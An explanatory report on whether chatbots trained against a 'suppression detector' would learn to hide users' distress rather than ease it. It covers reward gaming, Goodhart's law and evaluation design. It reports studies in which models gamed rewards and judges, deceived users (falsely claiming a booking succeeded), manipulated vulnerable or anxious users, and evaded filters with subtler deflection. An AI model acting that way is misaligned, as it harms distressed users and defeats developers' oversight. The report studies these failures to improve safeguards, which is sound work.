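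Many of these testers have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI and Meta are describing their own products. AI companies pay mpathic for advice, though mpathic discloses this and says it applies the same standards to everyone. Transluce is a nonprofit, but it relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for anonymized patterns from real chats. The findings may still be right, but outsiders could more easily trust a company's detector if they could check its errors themselves.

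The subtle cues in these tests were usually written into the conversation for the model to find, but a user who has given up may leave none. In the second midnight chat, a detector of expressed distress would have the most evidence when the user says that she felt humiliated, less when she writes "I guess", and almost none by the time she says goodnight. *K-Bench* (2026), another test of mental health conversations, warns that an exchange can become unsafe when a model fails to return to an ambiguous disclosure. A saved note that she had felt humiliated, and that the chatbot had answered with a platitude, would allow the chatbot to return to the subject in the next chat. It would also keep a record of one bad night after she may have got over it.

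## What happens when a dialogue system is trained against the detector?

Training a chatbot against a suppression detector may teach it to resolve distress or to suppress it in ways the detector misses. In second-order gaming, the chatbot first learns to suppress distress, then learns to do so without triggering the detector. Nobody seems to have trained a chatbot against the five signatures, singly or combined. The concern about gaming is based on the training incentives and on experiments in which chatbots learned to exploit other imperfect scores.

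### Three policies and one penalty

Suppose a developer adds a penalty for suspected suppression to a reward for calm users:

reward = −E − λS

E is the distress that users express by the end of a chat, from 0 to 10. S is the detector's suppression score, here the share of chats it flags. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much S counts. Training favours the policy whose reward is closest to zero.

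The user with the harsh manager could be talking to any of three policies:

- Policy A works the problem through. It asks what her manager said and helps her plan a reply. She is still annoyed at the end and says so, but she feels much better.
- Policy B deflects crudely. It suggests a breathing exercise, and she writes, "I guess."
- Policy C also deflects, but it draws her out with long, warm replies and easy questions about her evening. She writes plenty and never gets back to the meeting.

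The numbers below are invented averages over many chats.

| Policy | E | S | Underlying distress | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 5 | Reward at λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 3 | −4 | −4.5 | −10 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 7 | −1 | −5 | −49 |
| C | 1 | 0.15 | 7 | −1 | −1.75 | −10 |

Without a penalty, B and C tie for best. At λ = 5, the penalty pushes B below A, as the developer intended, but C is now well ahead of both. If the chatbot had first learned policy B, the developer would see suspected suppression fall by more than 80% after retraining, with users sounding as calm as before, but their underlying distress would still be 7.

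A heavier penalty eventually favours A. It overtakes C when λ is greater than the gap in E divided by the gap in S:

λ > (4 − 1) ÷ (0.15 − 0.1) = 60

A needs a λ of only about 4.3 to overtake B, because the detector separates those two policies easily. If C's suppression score were 0.1 or lower, no penalty would be heavy enough for A to win.

A very heavy penalty also lowers the reward of good policies that the detector flags by mistake. Suppose policy D solves the problem quickly and the user leaves with a short "Thanks, that's it." Her underlying distress is 2, the lowest under any of the policies, and E is 1, but the detector flags 30% of such chats because the replies are short and compliant. At λ = 60, D's reward is −19, compared with −10 for A and C.

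### Why a detector that worked can stop working

The detector in this example could have done well in testing. Suppose the developer tried it on 1,000 chats in which an untrained chatbot had deflected the user, 950 of them crudely and 50 warmly. If it flagged 80% of the crude deflections and 15% of the warm ones, it caught about 77% overall. Once training has made nearly every deflection warm, the detector still flags each kind at the same rate, but its overall rate falls to about 15% because few crude deflections remain.

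This is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its link with the goal, all of which can affect a suppression detector.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to conditions in which the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Long, warm deflections were rare in the test chats, so the developer had little chance to learn how the detector would score them.

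In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what it is meant to reflect. If a detector treats short replies as a sign that the user has given up, a chatbot can remove that sign by asking about dinner and getting a longer reply, but the user may still have given up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with the length of a model's answers. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better.

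Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goal. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story that the British in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the incentive adds the regulator's measure to the agent's existing goal. The developer's formula has the same structure, with −E as the existing goal and −λS as the addition. The agent then raises its score by changing something the regulator assumed would stay fixed. The chatbot does this by changing the warmth and length of its replies.

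*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of 2022 as unlikely to be capable of adversarial strategies. However, a policy can end up like C without making plans or even representing the detector. If it produces a few warm deflections by chance, training reinforces them.

Regressional Goodhart is milder. If a developer tries 50 versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the lowest suppression score, detector error probably made that score lower than it should be. If the real differences between versions and the detector's errors follow bell curves with the same spread, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is real on average. The developer has still probably chosen a better-than-average chatbot.

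*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes cases where optimizing a measure too hard becomes useless (weak Goodhart) from cases where it does harm (strong Goodhart). Moving from B to C is useless, since underlying distress stays at 7. It would be harmful if the long, pleasant chat also kept the user up until two. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very badly wrong. If its errors are nearly always small, the best-scoring replies should be reasonably good, but if a few rare replies score far higher than they should, a thorough search for high scores will tend to find them.

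### Training for a simulated user's approval

The closest experiment to second-order gaming rewarded models for users' approval instead of their calm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models, mainly the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs up from simulated users. In each round, the latest version of the model replied to users, another model simulated their feedback, and training made the approved replies more likely. The simulations covered 28 kinds of situation, including therapy-like chats, requests for political opinions and attempts to book a trip.

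In the therapy-like chats, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they would approve if the chatbot encouraged them. When every user was gameable, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence, although its original developer had trained it for safety.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users gameable. The model learned to encourage those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It distinguished the two groups using the character descriptions that came with each chat, and the effect persisted when those descriptions no longer called the gameable users gullible.

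A developer who looked only at averages could easily miss this kind of targeting. If a suppression score rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for 2% of users and stays at 0.1 for the rest, the average rises only to 0.114.

Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. With 2% gameable users, the trained model did no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-like chats.

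They also tried filters, which are closer to a suppression penalty. They used GPT-4o-mini to check each conversation and veto the harmful ones, so that training couldn't reinforce them. In one version, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy-like chats, the filter removed much of the problematic material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that passed.

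The booking chats most closely resemble the move from policy B to policy C. The booking tool always failed, and users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot admitted this. Without a filter, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. With a filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for users to notice than the lie, which they would eventually have discovered.

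Reading the model's reasoning might not have revealed the problem either. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private space to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A chatbot that had learned to change the subject might similarly justify this as giving the user a break.

Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. But the researchers had written the users' weaknesses into the simulation, and the harm was encouragement rather than silence. They argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users gave such feedback. This is plausible, though we can't tell from their experiment how large that minority is.

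### Evidence since 2024

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that OpenAI attributed a public episode of sycophancy in its commercial chatbot to a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the three-policy example, that would be like leaving the penalty in place but making λ too small to matter.

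Later research also tested whether software can detect an assistant that exploits distress. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a sales goal hidden from the customer and collected 619,600 replies, including some written without a goal for comparison. One customer, who says money is extremely tight, asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal, but when it had one, it cited her tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

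The assistants exploited distress as well. Across the nine open-source models, an openly stated sales goal increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more when customers said they were anxious than when they said they were calm. GPT-6.1-sol, however, hardly ever promoted the operator's choice.

Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that identified exploitative replies with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models without this training averaged 62% at best. The trained detectors also worked on new models and on assistants instructed to hide their goal, but they were less accurate on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

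Instructing the assistants to hide didn't defeat these detectors, which is encouraging. But the assistants weren't told which replies the detectors caught, whereas training against a detector provides that feedback thousands of times. A detector for exploited money worries might also do poorly on suppressed grief, even before anyone trains a chatbot against it.

### Higher scores, worse replies

Companion chatbots have exploited the models used to judge them during training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a companion chatbot to be more empathetic and to sound more human. They first used existing language models to judge whether its replies sounded human, and the reward kept rising while the writing became stranger. One reply called the user a hero and a light, and ended by repeating "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classed it as human with a stated confidence of 95, citing the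 repetition as a sign of strong feeling.

The team then trained its own judges and tested them before using them as rewards.

| Judge | Accuracy before training | What happened when the chatbot trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness, reading only the reply | 91% | Replies sounded natural but ignored logic |
| Humanlikeness, reading the conversation too | 89% | Replies balanced naturalness and coherence better |
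| Empathy, giving a single number (WorldPM) | 98% | Replies soon grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy, reasoning before choosing between replies | 93% | The reward rose steadily, without sudden jumps |

In both pairs, the chatbot exploited the judge with the higher test accuracy. The two empathy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the reasoning judge had to give the right answer with the replies in both orders. For humanlikeness, the judge that read only the reply recognized 91% of a set of difficult examples that included strange replies from earlier training, compared with 31% for the judge that read the conversation. It still failed as a reward, so even a test that included known tricks didn't predict which judge the chatbot would exploit.

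The length problem fits causal Goodhart. The better replies in WorldPM's training data were usually longer, so WorldPM learned to reward length. Having it compare each reply with a good reference answer only delayed the problem, from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Zhang and colleagues had more success with their reasoning judge, but its steady training curves don't show that users felt better.

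*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) describes a small model trained to write the next line of an everyday conversation. A judge compared each attempt with what the person had actually written and awarded up to two points for matching its meaning and information. Seeing the right answer gave the judge an advantage that a suppression detector would lack.

The score rose to about 1.4 during training, or 1.8 if the model reasoned before answering. But two human raters who compared the trained model's lines with the real ones for 100 conversations never preferred the model's, though they had preferred the original, untrained model's lines 36.5% of the time. Training had made the replies wordy, too accommodating and full of unnecessary affirmations. Gandhi and colleagues tried many scoring rules, and the model usually learned to exploit them.

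Neither experiment involved a suppression detector, but policy C is hard to catch largely because it is wordy and agrees easily. RLVER trained a chatbot on a simulated user's emotion score, partly to avoid reward models that a policy could exploit. Adding a trained suppression detector to RLVER would bring back that kind of component.

Research on training models against monitors has had mixed results. *hacktrace* (2026) found that some detectors of cheating in code still work when used as penalties in training, while others fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training for truthfulness can reward subtler deception.

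### Why the penalty might work

The three-policy example favours C because its numbers make C easy to find and hard to detect. The penalty would work under different assumptions.

C may be harder to disguise than it is in the example. With λ at 5, A beats C if the detector gives C a score above 0.7. A detector that tracked whether the chatbot ever returned to the meeting might score C that high, because C would have to discuss the meeting to avoid detection. The chatbot could still discuss the meeting badly, but asking useful questions might then be the simplest way to get a good score.

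Some evidence suggests that a penalty can remain effective during training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that replies which exploited a reward model were unusual in that model's internal representation, compared with the replies the chatbot had given before reward training. This held across four language models and 15 datasets. They then penalized unusual replies during training, and report less exploitation and better replies.

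However, Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label which replies were exploitative, so any that GPT-4 missed would have counted as normal. Their method also depends on bad replies being unusual, as a wordy refusal to answer a simple question may be. Friendly conversation about dinner is ordinary, so the method could miss it.

Training may also be too weak to find C. An optimizer can reinforce only replies that the policy sometimes produces. If a successful warm deflection occurred once in a million chats and training sampled 160,000, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 15%. Williams and colleagues found that training over exchanges of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't produce much more harm than training over one or two. C's strategy takes several messages, so a similar limit might protect users for now.

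This protection could disappear as training methods improve. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart can involve a sharp change as optimization gets stronger, so good results from weak training offer limited reassurance about stronger training. C's replies are also ordinary. Chatbots can already be warm and ask about someone's evening, and Williams and colleagues' models needed only a few rounds to learn behaviour that their safety training had discouraged.

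Finally, helping people may be the easiest way to get a high reward. A scores poorly in the example because its users are still complaining a little. If A left E below 1.25 instead of at 4, it would beat C at λ = 5. That seems realistic for someone who is upset about a missing document and finds it during the chat. It is much less realistic for someone whose father has just died, who may feel better after talking but still have a lot of sadness to express. The same penalty could therefore encourage the system to help with small problems and deflect large ones.

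### What remains untested on real users

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained a chatbot with a suppression penalty and then checked whether real users were still distressed. Williams and colleagues note that repeatedly releasing their models to real people and retraining them on the feedback would be expensive and might be unethical. Gandhi and colleagues used human raters, but the raters judged lines from other people's conversations.

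*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied conversations about public policy, finance and health between models and people in the United States, Britain and India. It measured how often models used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed, but it didn't train models to avoid a detector. Jiang and colleagues cite research with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate didn't reliably predict its success. Counting suspicious replies may also be a poor guide to how users feel.

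We also don't know how real people would respond to policy C. The example assumes their underlying distress stays at 7, but some might be comforted by a long, friendly chat even if it never mentioned their problem. Others might notice that the chatbot kept avoiding the subject and complain, which would raise E and lower the reward for C. A third group might enjoy the chat and write cheerfully, but still lie awake afterwards thinking about the meeting.

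## How can the signals be kept informative?

A developer can keep a suppression detector informative by not using it to train the chatbot and by checking it against evidence that the chatbot can't easily influence, such as how users feel days later. These safeguards require money, time or some loss of privacy, and most of them become less effective if the developer starts using the results to choose between chatbots.

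### Keeping the detector out of the reward

In an audit-only arrangement, the developer trains the chatbot without the detector, runs the detector on the finished version, and discards that version if it fails. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why this differs from training against the detector. It concerns AI systems with bad goals, but its numbers also work for chatbots. Suppose 10 of a developer's 100 training ideas would produce a chatbot that resolves distress, and the other 90 would produce one that suppresses it. The audit passes 90% of the chatbots that resolve distress and 10% of those that suppress it, which is nine of each, so a chatbot that passes has a 50% chance of being one that resolves distress.

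The developer could instead penalize failing the audit during training. If a bad chatbot can pass with a small change in style, training will probably produce that change. Nearly every chatbot then passes, so the chance that a passing chatbot is good falls back to 10%. The post assumes that the audit is this easy to get around, and training against a harder one could work better.

With these numbers, only 18 ideas in 100 lead to a pass, so a developer who audits only at the end would need five or six full training runs to get one. The developer also gives up any benefit the detector could have had in training. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful kept in reserve, and that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure afterwards.

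Choosing among finished chatbots can also weaken the audit, because real developers learn from failures. If they notice that chatbots that ask about the user's evening tend to pass, they may build more of them. The example leaves this out and assumes that bad chatbots pass only by luck, so trying more ideas doesn't change their pass rate. Suppose instead that learning raises that rate from 10% to 60%. Then 54 bad chatbots pass along with the nine good ones, and only 14% of the chatbots that pass are good.

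This pressure is weaker than the pressure from training because the developer sees perhaps a few dozen scores, whereas an optimizer can adjust the policy after thousands of conversations. Developers can weaken it further by setting the pass mark in advance, accepting any version that meets it rather than seeking the highest score, and replacing the audit after many uses. None of this helps much if good chatbots are very rare. If only 1% are good, and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a chatbot that passes has about a 2% chance of being good.

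### Asking people a few days later

The developer can check the audit against a follow-up questionnaire. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) show that this is practical in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* They randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either a chatbot session of about 20 minutes or questionnaires alone. A week later, distress on a 16-question scale had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the questionnaire-only group. After about a month, the gap had shrunk from 5.6 points to 2.6, mainly because the questionnaire-only group had improved further.

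The transcripts alone would have been poor evidence of this, because the chatbot was instructed to finish by asking what felt different or new.

About a third of the participants didn't answer after a week. Menzel and colleagues sent the one-month questionnaire only to people who had completed the first day's session and survey, which left out 27 of the 121 people in the chatbot group. Those 27 would include anyone who gave up on the chatbot halfway through.

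Choosing people at random doesn't make the answers a random sample, because people decide whether to reply. *Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009) evaluated two new English therapy services. At one, in Doncaster, staff wrote to 893 randomly chosen former patients an average of about ten months after treatment, and phoned those who didn't respond. Only 51% gave answers, and they had been less depressed at the end of treatment than former patients in general.

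Clark and colleagues could also measure how much missing answers would have distorted the results. Both services asked about depression and anxiety at every session, so they had a final score for nearly everyone, including people who dropped out. They asked for other information less often, and many patients never completed those forms. On average, patients who completed the other forms improved 1.72 times as much in depression and anxiety as those who didn't. If half of a service's patients answered and the same ratio applied, an average based only on those patients would overstate improvement by about a quarter.

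People who don't answer a questionnaire may be more or less distressed than those who do. *Using flawed, uncertain, proximate and sparse (FUPS) data* points out that in children's mental health services, patients who improve quickly may stop coming before anyone gives them a second questionnaire. *A review of excluded groups and non-response in population-based mental health surveys* reports that when Australian researchers followed up people who had not answered a national survey, they found more distress in Perth than the original survey had, and less in Sydney. A developer therefore can't correct the results by assuming that everyone who didn't respond was distressed.

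The developer could ask a short question before every chat, as the English services did at every session. Those services later aimed to collect before-and-after scores from at least 90% of patients seen twice or more, according to *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders*. But unlike a therapy patient, someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may not expect a questionnaire and may find it irritating, and anyone who never opens the chatbot again won't see the question. The developer could phone a small random group of non-responders, or pay them to answer, and use their answers to estimate what the others would have said.

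Longer follow-ups lose more people. In *Living with AI Companions*, only 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users answered again about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who responds again and adjusts the results for it. This can help, but it depends on assumptions about the missing people that researchers can't fully check with the data.

### Assigning users to policies at random

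To find out whether a chatbot's replies cause lingering distress, the developer needs to randomly assign users to different reply policies and compare their follow-up answers. Menzel and colleagues compared a chatbot with no chatbot, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared Replika with another activity. Neither comparison can show which of two ways of replying is better.

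In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared five versions of one language model, which they made by adjusting its internal activity. The versions' replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. People felt slightly better (by 2.5 percentage points) after talking to the warmer versions than after talking to the colder ones. After a month, however, emotional health did not detectably differ, and the estimate was precise enough to make a difference much larger than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely.

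A developer who rewarded mood at the end of each chat would have chosen a warmer version, with no lasting benefit. This doesn't show that the warmer versions suppressed distress, since people may have enjoyed the chats and later forgotten them.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, such a trial needs about 1,570 answers for each policy. If half of the users respond, the developer would need to enroll more than 3,000 per policy.

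Random assignment doesn't prevent bias in the comparison if one policy makes unhappy users less likely to answer. Suppose two policies each have 1,000 users, and 60% of the users who feel fine answer a questionnaire a week later.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Users still distressed | 300 | 400 |
| Share of distressed users who answer | 40% | 20% |
| Distressed users among those who answer | 120 of 540 (22%) | 80 of 440 (18%) |

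Policy B leaves more people distressed, but it looks better because more of its distressed users have given up on the service and ignore its questionnaire. A developer should investigate B's lower response rate (44%, against 54%) before concluding that B is better.

People may also respond differently to a chatbot they didn't choose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), named for this finding, used a four-week trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT. A policy that does badly when the developer assigns it might suit people who would have picked it.

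### Simulated users with something to hide

In a simulation, the developer can measure suppression directly because the simulated user's underlying distress is stored as a number. The simulated users in earlier sections mostly say what they feel, but a useful test needs users who can stop expressing distress that they still have.

*EmoHarbor* (2026) has part of the necessary structure. One program updates the simulated user's thoughts, emotional state and goals after each reply, and another writes the user's next message. The chatbot sees only the messages, while an evaluator can also see the hidden states. *TEA-Bench* (2026) instructs its simulated users to begin tentatively and not to explain their situation fully, which adds some reticence.

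To test suppression, the simulator could store a user's underlying distress (D, from 0 to 10) and willingness to express it (W, from 0 to 1). Expressed distress would be E = D × W, and hidden distress would be D − E. A helpful reply would lower D, and a dismissive reply would lower W. For example, a simulated version of the user with the harsh manager could start with D = 8 and W = 1, meaning that she says everything she feels.

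| | Start | After a suppressing policy | After a resolving policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying distress (D) | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Willingness to express it (W) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Expressed distress (E) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden distress (D − E) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

She sounds equally calm after both conversations, but only the suppressing policy has increased her hidden distress. A developer could test a detector as follows:

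1. Train one policy to lower E and another to lower D, then check the stored numbers to confirm that the first suppresses distress and the second resolves it.
2. Build the detector from conversations with other policies, using simulated users that a different language model plays.
3. Run both policies with the same new users, and pair up conversations that end equally calmly.
4. Have the detector pick the suppressed conversation in each pair. Guessing would be right half of the time.

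Some of the simulated users should be reserved from the start, and others should become less talkative because they are tired, whatever the chatbot does. If the detector flags these users, it is detecting quietness rather than suppression. The developer could then train the suppressing policy against the detector and run the test again. If the detector's accuracy drops while D stays high, the policy has learned second-order gaming, and the developer has found this out without exposing real people to it.

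Passing this test wouldn't show that the detector works on people, largely because the developer decides how much hidden distress shows in the simulated user's words. If the program that writes her messages is given D = 8, "I'm fine" may sound strained, and the detector can learn to recognize that strain. If the program is given only E = 2, her message contains no trace of the remaining distress, and the detector has to rely on what happened earlier in the chat. Real people presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, but nobody knows where, and the simulation can't be used to find out.

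Simulated users differ from people in other ways too. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) notes that people are often unsure what their problem is, while some simulators give long, orderly explanations. Experts preferred its own simulator in 69.5% of comparisons, but only other simulators were compared. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) checks every simulated message for consistency with the character before sending it. This keeps the simulated user in character, but it might remove the uncharacteristic remarks that real people make when upset. Developers could at least measure the differences first. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) does this by comparing how much emotion and personal information simulated and real users express.

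We would learn more from a detector's failure than from its success. A detector that can't find suppression in a simple simulation, where the developer knows the right answer, probably shouldn't be trusted with people.

### Checking what the chatbot does

An auditor can also examine the chatbot's replies, which, unlike the user's feelings, are visible in the transcript. This is less likely to penalize people who write briefly or politely. The auditor might check whether the chatbot follows up when a user mentions a painful feeling, returns to a subject it cut short, and makes disagreement easy. In the second midnight chat, the chatbot did none of these after the user wrote that she felt humiliated.

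*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited about 47,000 turns of real conversation with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. A language model sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as distress about an event or distress about oneself, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, emotional validation or a follow-up question. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would explain observed behaviour, to estimate how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message.

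GPT-4.1 tended to answer distress with advice, while Replika more often asked questions. In a study where 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks, the probability that it asked a follow-up question when users expressed distress about themselves fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere became more common, but substantive pushback made up only 8% of this increase.

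Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement. They checked that the mix of user messages hadn't changed much, and a second language model's labels showed the same decline. But GPT-4.1 had access to earlier sessions, so it may have needed fewer questions. The study also doesn't show whether users felt worse as the questions became rarer. The inferred rewards describe the chatbot's behavior and don't establish what its developer trained it to do.

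The method uses only the user's latest message, so it can't show whether a chatbot returned to a subject from ten minutes earlier. An auditor would need to track each trouble through the whole conversation to see that. For common situations, the auditor could probably skip the inverse reinforcement learning, since simple counts of replies predicted new conversations about as well overall.

Chu and colleagues suggest making sustained follow-up a training target, but a chatbot could then learn to follow up by rote. It could score perfectly by ending every message with "How does that sit with you?", even though users in an earlier interview study complained about chatbots that ended every reply with a question. It could also say "Tell me if I've got this wrong" after suggesting a breathing exercise, then suggest the same exercise again when the user says it was wrong.

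A better audit would test whether the user's answer changes the chatbot's advice. The auditor could take a real conversation in which the chatbot invited disagreement and create two versions of the user's next message, "Yes, that's right" and "No, it isn't about sleep." If the chatbot gives much the same advice after both, it invited disagreement but didn't act on it. A chatbot could also learn to pass this test, for instance by apologizing and offering different advice that is no more relevant, so the auditor would still need to know how users felt later.

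### Consent and the right to drop a subject

These safeguards require developers to collect more information about people at vulnerable moments. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their scores for the other signs of attachment. But someone who is comfortable telling a chatbot about her manager hasn't necessarily agreed to let a researcher read the conversation.

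Researchers can limit the intrusion. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* used chats that people had knowingly donated, and it used the labels to describe groups rather than to judge individuals. Chu and colleagues worked with transcripts already stripped of names and other identifying details, paraphrased any excerpts, and had people read only a small number of the transcripts. They also warn that someone could use findings like theirs to keep vulnerable users engaged.

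A follow-up message can reveal a secret. "Are you still upset about your manager?" could appear on a phone lying on a desk at work. A general question such as "How have you been this week?" is safer, though less informative. The developer should ask the user in advance for permission to follow up, preferably when she isn't distressed, and let her withdraw it later. Respecting refusals may make the sample less representative, but the developer should still ask and report the refusal rate.

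Another problem with trials is that researchers might knowingly give some people worse support. They can reasonably compare two policies when nobody knows which is better, as long as users have agreed and they stop the trial if one group does clearly worse. It would be hard to justify giving distressed people a policy that the developer had trained to suppress their distress, so researchers should test that policy in a simulation.

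Auditing for dropped subjects could also make chatbots pester people. If a user writes, "I'd rather not talk about it," an auditor should count leaving the subject alone as a good reply. If the user has only gone quiet after a poor answer, the chatbot could return to the subject once, say that they needn't discuss it, and accept whatever they say. A chatbot could exploit the credit for respecting refusals by asking, "Shall we leave that for now?" whenever a conversation becomes painful, so the auditor should separately count refusals that the chatbot prompted. Some people who decline will still be distressed, and the developer won't be able to tell which.
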